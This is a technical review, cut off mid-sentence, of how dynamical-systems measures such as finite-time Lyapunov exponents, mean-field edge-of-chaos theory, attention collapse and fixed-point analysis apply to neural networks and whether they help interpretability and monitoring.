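# Dynamical-systems measures of neural network activity as tools for interpretability and monitoring

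## What is measured, and along which kind of time

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that gives the next state. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and speed, and the rule comes from Newton's laws. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a sequence of states called a trajectory. When time moves in whole steps, the rule is a function $F$, and the state after $x_t$ is $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$.

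Artificial neural networks fit this description, because they compute by passing a list of numbers through one operation after another. Since the early 1980s, physicists have therefore studied them with tools developed for magnets, fluids and weather. These tools reduce motion in thousands of dimensions to a few numbers, such as the rate at which small disturbances grow. If those numbers track something real, they could help with interpretability, which means understanding what happens inside a network, and with monitoring, which means noticing when a model goes wrong while it trains or runs. Much of the tools' appeal is that they need no prior theory of what the model represents. But a number that exists for every system may carry little information about a particular network.

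### Depth, training and generation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) distinguishes three ways of iterating such a model and calls them clocks.

In depth, the state is the residual stream of all the tokens together, and each layer adds an update to it:

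$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad \ell = 0, \dots, L-1.$$

The function $f^{\ell}$ contains attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a small network that acts on each token separately. The weights and the input text stay fixed. Each trajectory is one forward pass of $L$ steps.

In training, the state is the full set of weights $\theta$, millions to billions of numbers, and the rule is the optimizer:

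$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t P_t \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; \mathcal{B}_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a score of how badly the model predicts a small random batch of text $\mathcal{B}_t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, or step size. $P_t$ is a rescaling that some optimizers apply to the gradient; it has no effect in plain gradient descent. The random batches make the system noisy, and the update rule changes with the learning rate over a run.

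In generation, the state is the context $s_n$, i.e. the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The model assigns a score to every possible next token, divides the scores by a temperature $T$, converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, and draws one token:

$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n)/T\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1}).$$

As $T$ approaches zero the draw becomes deterministic and the top-scoring token always wins.

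These processes are nested. Every generated token requires a complete forward pass, and every training step changes the function that both depth and generation iterate. Calling a model "stable" therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify the process. For example, the same network can amplify disturbances from layer to layer and yet repeat one sentence until it reaches its token limit.

Generation also requires choosing what to track, and researchers disagree on this. Farid takes the whole context as the state. It grows by one token per step, so the system can never return to an earlier state, and claims about loops apply only to the most recent tokens. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, instead assume a fixed-length window that drops its oldest entry at each step, and plot only the internal vector of the newest token. They call its path across generated tokens at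 a fixed layer "horizontal", and the path of one token up through the layers "vertical". The newest vector does not determine the next one, which also depends on earlier tokens through attention. A horizontal path is therefore only a projection of the full motion, and two such paths can meet even when the underlying states differ.

Two texts sampled from the same prompt will diverge simply because sampling is random, which is not chaos. To exclude this effect, Jaca and colleagues add a small perturbation of known size to the vectors that encode the prompt and then run the model deterministically.

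### The growth of a small change

Suppose a small vector $\delta$ displaces the state $x$. To first order the next state shifts by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial F_i / \partial x_j$. In a transformer, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, set it out, each layer has its own Jacobian $J_\ell$. It equals the identity matrix plus the derivative of the layer's update, because the layer adds to the stream and does not replace it. Over $K$ steps the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians together:

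$$\delta_K \approx J_{K-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0.$$

A matrix turns a small ball of possible displacements into an ellipsoid. The factors by which it stretches or squeezes the ball along the ellipsoid's axes are its singular values, and the largest, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the worst case over all directions. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of that worst case, averaged over the steps:

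$$\Lambda_K(x_0) = \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma_{\max}\big(J_{K-1} \cdots J_0\big).$$

A largest exponent of 0.1 over 30 layers means that the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. A largest exponent of −0.1 means that every direction shrinks by at least that factor. There are as many exponents as dimensions. Researchers focus mostly on the largest because a generic displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component dominates in the long run (Clark, 2026, *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*).

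*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to simple fully connected networks, with the layer index as time. Each Jacobian is a weight matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix of activation-function slopes, one per neuron. Each slope depends on how strongly the input drives that neuron, so the exponent depends on both the network and the input.

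Averaging the exponents of individual layers overestimates the exponent of the whole stack unless each layer's most stretched output direction is the one that the next layer stretches most. Without that alignment, the largest singular value of the product is smaller than the product of the layers' largest singular values.

The matrices are also very large. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, carries 4,096 numbers per token, so the Jacobian of one layer on a text of sixteen tokens has over four billion entries. Power iteration avoids building it. The procedure starts from a random vector $v$ of length one and computes $Jv$ by forward-mode automatic differentiation, which gives the derivative of the output along a single direction. It then multiplies the result by the transpose $J^\top$ using reverse-mode differentiation, the same operation that supplies gradients in training. After rescaling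 to length one it repeats. *MIMFlow* (2026), a paper on image generation, writes the step as

$$v_{k+1} = \frac{J^\top (J v_k)}{\lVert J^\top (J v_k) \rVert}, \qquad \sigma_{\max} \approx \lVert J v \rVert \text{ at convergence}.$$

This works because each round multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th input axis by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component with the largest factor comes to dominate. Farid used ten rounds per estimate. Applying the same routine to several layers at once gives the exponent of the stack without forming the product of their matrices. No unit vector can stretch by more than $\sigma_{\max}$, so stopping too early can only underestimate it.

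### A matrix worked by hand

Textbooks usually judge stability by eigenvalues and not by singular values. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. If all the eigenvalues of a matrix are below one in absolute value, repeated application of it eventually shrinks everything to zero. For a symmetric matrix the two sets of numbers agree up to sign. In general they can lie very far apart, as in

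$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5, so applying $A$ repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero eventually, but some vectors grow first. For example, $A$ sends $(0, 1)$ to $(10, 0.5)$, which is about ten times as long. A second application gives $(10, 0.25)$, and a third gives $(7.5, 0.125)$. After $n$ steps the top-right entry of $A^n$ is $10n \times 0.5^{\,n-1}$. The factor $n$ cancels the halving at the second step, and the entry shrinks at every step after that.

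| Steps | Largest stretch | Finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.02 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 10.01 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | −0.62 |

The long-run exponent is $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, and the measured value has still not quite reached it after a hundred steps. The system would appear expansive if measured for four steps but contracting if measured for ten, and each result would be correct over that period.

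*Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) traces such temporary growth to eigenvectors that are not at right angles to one another. A matrix without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors is called non-normal. If the lower-right entry of $A$ is changed to 0.4, for example, the eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.01)$, which are almost parallel. The vector $(0, 1)$ is then 100 times the first minus 100 times the second, a difference between two long vectors that nearly cancel. After one step, the multiples shrink to 50 and 40, so the vectors cancel less completely and the result is about ten times as long as the original vector.

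Non-normal growth also occurs in networks. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) finds that random networks, which are stable only when the coupling strength $g$ is below 1, already amplify particular inputs strongly once $g$ passes $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) calculates that, with sufficiently skewed eigenvectors and a largest eigenvalue of 0.99, temporary growth during training could last about 700 steps and could not be detected from the eigenvalues. That figure comes from an upper bound, not a measurement. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the Jacobians of trained language models and found that the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are strongly non-normal.

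The largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, can also mislead, because it measures gain in the most amplified direction, and the state may not be moving in that direction. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that solve hard Sudoku puzzles by applying the same learned step repeatedly. One such model was run for 512 steps, and the analysis covered the puzzles it had solved within the first 16. Along the direction in which the internal state was still moving, the median one-step gain was 0.25, a strong contraction. At the same states, $\sigma_{\max}$ was about 27, which alone would suggest strong instability even though the state had almost settled.

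### Fixed points, attractors and chaos

Exponents describe how motion spreads, and a second family of terms describes where it ends up. A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself, $F(x^*) = x^*$. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. The classic neural example is John Hopfield's 1982 memory network, reviewed in *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023). Each neuron is on or off, and at every step its new state is the sign of a weighted sum of the others' states. Hopfield chose the weights so that each stored pattern lies at or very near a fixed point. If a damaged version of a pattern falls in the right basin, it moves to that fixed point, which is how the network recalls the pattern. With $N$ neurons, this works for up to about $0.14N$ random patterns.

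A limit cycle is an attractor made of a repeating sequence of states. A language model stuck on one sentence is close to a limit cycle. Chaos is motion that stays bounded, never repeats, and separates nearby trajectories exponentially, so its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. Repeatedly doubling a number also gives a positive exponent, $\log 2$, but it isn't chaotic because the number grows without bound. Criticality, or the edge of chaos, is the boundary where small perturbations on average neither grow nor shrink and the exponent is zero. Random networks cross such a boundary as their couplings strengthen. Training has its own boundary, the edge of stability, which the learning rate sets.

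Most of these terms strictly refer to what happens after infinitely many steps. The Lyapunov exponent, for example, is the limit of $\Lambda_K$ as $K$ goes to infinity. Clark states that a theorem of Valery Oseledets guarantees this limit exists if the system has a stable long-run distribution of states, and that the exponents are then the same for every typical trajectory. A transformer does not meet these conditions when depth is treated as time. It has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so there is no single rule to iterate and no further step after the last layer. One could invent further layers, but the limit would then depend on which layers were chosen.

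Only finite-time exponents remain, and they lack several useful properties of the infinite-time limit. They vary from input to input, as Storm and colleagues stress. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) notes that in networks with continuous depth, they can also depend heavily on which initial perturbations one follows, especially over short time spans. They also depend on the scale of the state. Rescaling the state doesn't change the infinite-time limit, but if the vectors leaving a twelve-layer model are ten times larger only because of scale, the exponent rises by $(\log 10)/12$, about 0.19. Farid therefore subtracts the growth in the norm of the residual stream when reporting exponents for single layers. Exponents from two papers are comparable only if both papers treat this growth the same way.

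Recursive models such as the Sudoku solvers are the exception because they apply one block repeatedly with the same weights. Krishna and colleagues could therefore run them far past their intended 16 steps to test whether the state settles.

### The rival methods, and a score for detectors

Most interpretability research works at the level of features, tying particular directions or components inside a model to particular meanings or functions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, for instance to predict from one layer whether a statement is true. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, ideally with each direction matching a recognisable concept. Circuit analysis traces a computation through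 specific attention heads and other components. Fernando and Guitchounts say these methods identify what individual components represent but leave a gap in explaining how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a disturbance. Jaca and colleagues similarly distinguish bottom-up explanation by circuits from global properties such as stability and divergence.

Monitors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against its false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the score carries information but tends to rank positives below negatives. AUROC doesn't account for how rare positives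 are, so it can make a monitor look more useful than it is. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 might catch 70 percent of faulty outputs while raising false alarms on 10 percent of sound ones. If one output in a thousand is faulty, 100,000 outputs would produce 70 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

Any of the measures above can be applied to a trained model and then judged by three criteria. First, knowing the measure's value should help someone understand how the model reaches its output and say what would happen if a part of the model changed. Second, the measure should make correct predictions on runs or inputs that weren't used to choose it or its threshold, and early enough for someone to act on them. Third, it should do better than simpler measures, such as the training loss, the length of an activation vector or the probability a model assigns to its own answer. These take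 almost no computation, so an exponent that merely rises and falls with one of them isn't worth the extra computation.

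## Theory of signals in random, untrained networks

The most developed theory that treats a network's layers as the time steps of a dynamical system is about untrained networks. Before training, the weights are set to random numbers whose typical size is chosen by whoever trains the network. In a deep network, this choice can determine whether training works at all. Differences between inputs fade from layer to layer if the weights are too small, and small differences become large if the weights are too large. Random weights also make the mathematics manageable, because an average over many random numbers is predictable even when the individual numbers are not. Physicists call this kind of calculation mean-field theory.

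### Two recursions and the quantity χ

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied mean-field theory to fully connected networks, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. Neuron $i$ of layer $\ell$ computes

$$z_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{\ell}\, \phi(z_j^{\ell-1}) + b_i^{\ell},$$

where $N$ is the width of the layer and $\phi$ is the activation function, a fixed curve that makes the network nonlinear. Each weight $W_{ij}$ is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Each bias $b_i$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$. The division by $N$ keeps the sum at about the same size however wide the layer is, and "weight variance" below always means $\sigma_w^2$.

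When $N$ is large, each $z_i$ is a sum of many independent terms, so the values across a layer follow a bell curve centred on zero. A single number then describes the whole layer, the mean squared value $q^{\ell}$. Passing the bell curve through $\phi$ gives the value for the next layer:

$$q^{\ell} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{\ell-1}}\,\zeta)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

with $\zeta$ a standard Gaussian variable. This is a dynamical system with one dimension in place of thousands. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that stays between −1 and 1, $q$ settles at a fixed point $q^*$, often within four layers.

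To learn anything, a network must also keep different inputs apart. Let $c^{\ell}$ be the correlation between the signals that two inputs produce in layer $\ell$: it is 1 if the two signals are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Once both signals have reached the size $q^*$,

$$c^{\ell} = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)\big] + \sigma_b^2\Big),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussians of variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^{\ell-1}$. The value $c = 1$ is always a fixed point, since identical inputs give identical outputs. Whether nearly identical inputs move toward it or away from it depends on the slope of the map there, which works out as

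$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\big].$$

The Jacobian also gives $\chi$, because it is built from the same slopes and weights. The squared length of a random perturbation therefore changes by a factor of $\chi$ per layer on average. The corresponding growth rate of the length is $\tfrac12 \log\chi$, which is the counterpart of the Lyapunov exponent in this setting.

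If $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where any two inputs become more alike with each layer until the network gives practically the same output for both. If $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate and their correlation settles at a lower value $c^*$ that doesn't depend on how similar they were at the start. The edge of chaos is the line $\chi = 1$ in the plane of the two variances. Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos" because the dynamics end at the last layer.

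Networks in the chaotic phase can represent very complicated functions. When Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks, the chaotic ones bent the circle into a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. They also proved that shallow networks cannot compute such functions efficiently. These results do not mean that training can find a useful function.

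### ReLU in numbers

The simplest case to work by hand is ReLU, a common activation function that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for half of a bell curve centred on zero and 0 for the other half. The mean squared slope is therefore one half, whatever the size of the signal, and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. Over 50 layers, small departures from $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ add up:

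| Weight variance | χ | Squared perturbation after 50 layers | Perturbation after 50 layers | Growth rate per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | × 0.005 | × 0.07 | −0.053 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | × 1 | × 1 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | × 117 | × 10.8 | +0.048 |

The positive exponent in the last row reflects only a change of scale, as with repeated doubling, and not chaos. The mean square of a ReLU output is $q/2$, so with zero biases the signal follows $q^{\ell} = (\sigma_w^2/2)\, q^{\ell-1}$ and its squared size grows 117-fold, just as the perturbation's does. The perturbation therefore has not grown relative to the signal. The growth in scale can still harm training, because the error signal that drives learning travels back through the same Jacobians and changes by the same factor.

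In a ReLU network with a weight variance of 2, any nonzero bias variance adds $\sigma_b^2$ to $q$ at every layer, so $q$ never settles. The edge of chaos for ReLU is therefore a single point, a weight variance of 2 with no biases, whereas for tanh it is a whole line of weight and bias variances.

### How deep a network can be

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the two recursions into a prediction about training. Close to its fixed point the correlation approaches $c^*$ by a constant factor per layer, so the remaining difference shrinks as $e^{-\ell/\xi}$. The depth scale $\xi$ is the number of layers over which the difference falls by a factor of $e$. In the ordered phase

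$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\log \chi},$$

which gives about 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\chi = 0.99$, and grows without limit as $\chi$ approaches 1. In the chaotic phase a similar formula applies, with the slope of the correlation map taken at $c^*$. Many depth scales down, the network's output carries almost no trace of which inputs resembled each other, and training has nothing to work with.

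The mean square of the backpropagated error signal changes by a factor of $\chi$ per layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore measured gradients in random networks of 240 layers and width 300 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

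For the main test they trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances from 1 to 4, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks learned when their depth was below roughly $6\xi$ and failed beyond it. With $\chi = 0.9$ the limit would be about 57 layers. The limit did not obviously depend on the data set, the training time or which of two optimizers they used. The factor of 6 is an empirical fit. At that depth the difference has shrunk by a factor of about 400, and the theory doesn't explain why training should fail there.

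Dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons during training, provided a sharper test of the theory. Two copies of the same input produce different outputs because different neurons are silenced for each, so $c = 1$ is no longer a fixed point and the edge of chaos disappears. Gradients can still keep a stable size. Dropout therefore separates badly scaled gradients from the loss of information about which inputs are alike, two possible causes of failure that otherwise occur together. Silencing only 1 percent of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the correlation depth scale tracked the depth limit at dropout rates of 1, 2 and 6 percent. This is better evidence for the theory than the fit of $6\xi$, because gradient size alone would have predicted that much deeper networks could be trained. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later described the maximum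 depth in this setting more precisely.

The result also holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, derived the same phase boundary for them and overlaid the $6\xi$ curve on a map of training accuracy on MNIST. They trained plain networks of 10,000 layers by initializing them on the boundary and choosing the initial filters carefully.

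### Why an average gain of 1 is not enough

The condition $\chi = 1$ fixes only an average. Over $L$ layers the mean squared singular value of the whole network's Jacobian is $\chi^L$, which is 1 at the edge of chaos, but a mean of 1 is compatible with most directions shrinking to almost nothing while a few grow a lot. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the full distribution. For a critical ReLU network with Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows with depth as

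$$\sigma_{\max}^2 \approx 2eL.$$

At 50 layers that is about 272, so the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of about 16.5 even though the average squared gain is exactly 1. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is $\log(16.5)/50$, or about 0.056, which is above the average growth rate in the table for a weight variance of 2.2. A positive largest exponent over a finite number of layers therefore does not prove that the network is in the chaotic phase.

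The stronger condition, dynamical isometry, requires every singular value of the Jacobian to be close to 1, so that the network preserves all small perturbations about equally. Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them, achieve this exactly if the network is linear. They fail with ReLU because it outputs zero for all negative inputs, which erases small perturbations to those inputs. They can succeed with tanh if the signal is small enough to stay mostly in the range around zero where tanh is nearly linear.

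Pennington and colleagues tested whether this matters by training 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, all initialized with $\chi = 1$. For each setting, they averaged over 30 random networks and tuned the learning rate separately. Orthogonal tanh networks with small signals learned orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks, and the ranking held across four optimizers. In the setting where isometry helped most, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights had a larger effect than changing the optimizer. Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked at a small nonzero signal size rather than at perfect isometry. At that size, the singular values stayed close together for longer during training.

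### Residual connections and normalization

Practical networks mostly don't rely on such careful tuning. They use two techniques that each change the calculation: residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, and normalization, which rescales the signal to a standard size.

Suppose a random layer multiplies the squared size of a perturbation by $g$ on average. A residual connection adds the unchanged perturbation to the layer's output, and because the two parts are uncorrelated on average, the factor becomes $1 + g$. Perturbations then cannot shrink on average, but they can explode. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, give a toy example with $L$ layers of one neuron each, all with weight $w$, where the output is $(1 + w)^L$ times the input. With $w = 1$ and 50 layers, the output is about $10^{15}$ times the input.

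Normalization controls this growth, and its effect depends on where it is applied. The original transformer normalizes after each addition (post-norm), which resets the signal to the same size. Many later transformers normalize only the copy that enters each layer (pre-norm), so each layer adds an update of roughly constant size to a stream that keeps growing. After $\ell$ layers, the next update accounts for only about $1/\ell$ of the stream's squared size. Perturbations therefore grow as a power of depth rather than exponentially, which softens the sharp boundary between order and chaos.

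Bachlechner and colleagues went further and multiplied each layer's update by a learned number that starts at zero. Every layer therefore initially passes its input through unchanged, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and dynamical isometry holds exactly. With this method, they trained fully connected networks of up to 10,000 layers and transformers of 120 layers, and a 12-layer transformer reached its target loss 56 percent faster on a standard text benchmark. By contrast, in the standard deep transformers they examined, a large share of the Jacobian's singular values were zero to machine precision at the start of training, so the layers erased variation along many directions.

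### Two ways for attention to fail

The layers of a transformer can lose the differences between the tokens of a text. Attention uses two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to compute a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and the token receives the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives how the average similarity between tokens changes from layer to layer, taking residual connections and normalization into account.

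If the query and key weights are very small, all scores are close to zero and every token receives the same average of the whole text. The token vectors become identical, which is called rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors then has rank one. If the query and key weights are very large, a few scores dominate, and each token takes nearly all its input from a handful of others, determined by the random weights. This is called entropy collapse because the attention weights have low entropy, and it makes training unstable.

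To find where one regime gives way to the other, Giorlandino and Goldt write the standard deviation of the scores as $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The largest of $T$ random scores also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T}$, so at this scaling a few top scores can just compete with the sum of all the others. The same competition occurs in the random energy model, a model of disordered magnets that Bernard Derrida solved in 1981. Borrowing its mathematics gives a critical value

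$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}},$$

where $q$ is the mean squared size of the token vectors and $p$ their average overlap. At the first layer of a post-norm model the vectors have size 1 and are nearly unrelated, so $\beta_c = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Above it, the sum of the squared attention weights is $1 - \beta_c/\beta$ in the limit of long texts. At $\beta = 1.8$ that is 0.21, equivalent to equal attention on about five tokens, however long the text.

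Residual connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so $\beta$ has to stay below $\beta_c$. The residual connection then needs a minimum strength $\alpha$, the factor that multiplies the old vector before the addition, and this second threshold rises with depth. The update formulas show why. When tokens are already similar, one attention layer multiplies the remaining dissimilarity by

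$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma_v^2},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the matrix that attention applies to the vectors it averages. With the value of 0.2 used in the experiments, the factor is 0.83 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.95 for $\alpha = 2$. Sixty layers at these rates would leave about 0.00002 of the dissimilarity in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

Plotting both thresholds gives a trainability diagram with $\beta$ on one axis and $\alpha$ on the other. Giorlandino and Goldt checked it by training models in the style of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

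| Layers | β | Residual strength α | Predicted regime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.0 | Rank collapse | Failed to train |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 and 2.0 | Trainable | Trained |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | Entropy collapse | Failed to train |

Every prediction was right, and the measured similarity between tokens in untrained models closely followed the calculated curves, layer by layer. The training runs locate the thresholds only roughly, placing the critical $\alpha$ for 60 layers between 1.0 and 1.5 and leaving a wide gap between the two values of $\beta$. The theory is exact only for infinitely long texts. For real lengths, it predicts a gradual transition that begins around $\beta_c/2$ instead of a sharp one. The diagram also omits the learning rate, although cutting it to a fifth partly cured entropy collapse in a one-layer model.

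Applying the diagram to current language models requires further care. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to earlier ones, rather than to the whole text as in BERT. In a 50-layer model of this kind, given about 200 tokens, the theory fitted the last 50 tokens well and the first 50 poorly. Pre-norm models also reach rank collapse much later than post-norm ones, consistent with the slower growth of their relative updates.

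### Networks of finite width

Mean-field theory treats layers as infinitely wide. In a real layer the averages fluctuate, and researchers disagreed about whether this moves the edge of chaos. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, settles the matter by following the logarithm of the squared distance between two inputs, which takes one random step per layer. The average step is

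$$\log\chi + \frac{a_1}{N},$$

where $a_1$ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the signal size. A network with $\chi = 1$ therefore still pulls inputs together, and the weight variance has to be somewhat larger to compensate. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, the increase is about $8/N$. At width 64 the formula gives 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14.

The effect comes from multiplying random factors. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean over many networks stays constant. In a typical network, though, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of about $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ every two layers, and the mean stays constant only because a few networks draw unusually many factors of 1.1. This is why simulations of single networks showed a shift that earlier calculations, which averaged over networks, did not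 find. The typical value is more relevant to training, because each training run starts from a single random network.

For ReLU, $a_1$ is −2.5, which considerably changes the values in the earlier table for narrow networks. At width 64 and a weight variance of 2.0, the typical squared perturbation after 50 layers is about 0.14 of its original size, compared with 1 in the infinite-width theory. At a variance of 2.2, it grows about 17-fold instead of the 117-fold that theory predicts. Gradients follow the same random walk. In tanh networks of width 64, the median squared gradient fell over 96 layers to 0.08 of its value at the output on the uncorrected edge of chaos, and to 0.83 on the corrected edge.

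Yet correcting the weight variance hardly changed how well networks learned. For each setting, Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST. With 32 layers, mean test accuracy was 95.2 percent with the correction and 95.1 percent without it. With 96 layers, the figures were 90.3 and 89.3 percent, a difference within the statistical error. A common rule that sets the weight variance to 1 reached only 71.3 percent at that depth. Most of the gain over such rules came from choosing a good point along the edge of chaos and scaling the first layer properly. The infinite-width theory was already accurate enough for choosing how to initialize the networks.

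### Necessary for depth, but not sufficient

Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* that being on the edge of chaos ($\chi = 1$) is necessary but not sufficient for optimal trainability. They trained 100-layer tanh networks at many points along the edge. At typical learning rates, accuracy on MNIST was about equally good up to a weight variance of roughly 2.5, then dropped. At larger weight variances, the signal is so large that most neurons sit on the flat ends of the tanh curve, where gradients are tiny. Smaller learning rates moved the drop to larger weight variances but made training slower.

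Criticality can be insufficient for other reasons too. In *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024) studied a version of ReLU that outputs zero until its input passes a positive threshold, which saves computation because most outputs are zero. On the edge of chaos, the fixed point $q^*$ of the signal size is stable only from below, so a chance fluctuation above it grows exponentially with depth, and deep networks fail to train even though $\chi = 1$. Capping the activation function's output makes the fixed point stable, and fully connected networks with the cap kept the accuracy of ordinary ReLU with 85 percent of their activations at zero.

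When Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one choice of orthogonal filters, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images at almost every depth, but accuracy on new images fell as depth increased. This was probably because very deep networks passed on only the spatially uniform part of the signal. A different choice of filters with the same $\chi$ removed the problem.

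The experiments support the view that deeper plain networks have to start closer to the edge of chaos, but not that every network has to start exactly there. A 20-layer network trains well at $\chi = 0.9$, where the maximum trainable depth, roughly $6\xi$, is 57 layers. Networks with dropout have no critical point but still train up to a certain depth. Residual connections and normalization further relax the need to start near the edge of chaos.

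An engineer can use the theory to tell, before running any computation, whether a design can begin to learn and which setting to change if it can't. Someone who has already built the network could get a similar warning by running a few inputs through it and comparing the gradients and correlations at the first layer with those at the last.

The theory is much less useful for interpretability because it assumes random weights. $\chi$ depends only on the activation function and the two variances, regardless of the data. If two networks share these settings, they start with the same $\chi$ even if one will learn handwriting and the other photographs, so $\chi$ can't be used to predict what either will represent. Training then makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the averages behind the recursions may no longer hold. Researchers therefore have to measure whether trained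 networks stay near criticality. Predicting whether a run will later diverge requires tools that track the run itself, such as Koopman analysis, which fits a linear rule to successive states.

Results for untrained networks can stop applying after a single update, as an example from the transformer theory shows. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate that, below $\beta_c$, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish for long texts. If this held throughout training, attention could not learn in the only regime where the model is trainable. But the calculation assumes that all pairs of tokens are equally similar, as they are at initialization, and the first update breaks that symmetry because it reaches the token vectors through the residual connections.

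## Fixed points in trained recurrent networks

Dynamical analysis has explained trained networks most fully where one rule acts again and again, as it does in a recurrent network. Such a network reads its input one item at a time. It keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and updates it at every step with the same function:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, for example a word. Time here runs along the input. A last set of weights, the readout, converts the hidden state into an answer. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, add learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each step, and researchers call a network without gates "vanilla". Training adjusts the weights inside $F$ until the answers are good, but it gives no account of how $F$ produces them.

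### Finding the states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed studying a trained recurrent network by starting from the states that it leaves unchanged or almost unchanged. Near such a state, the network's dynamics are approximately linear and so easy to analyse.

Their method begins by holding the input constant, usually at zero, so that $F$ depends on the state alone. The distance that a state moves in one step then gives a score:

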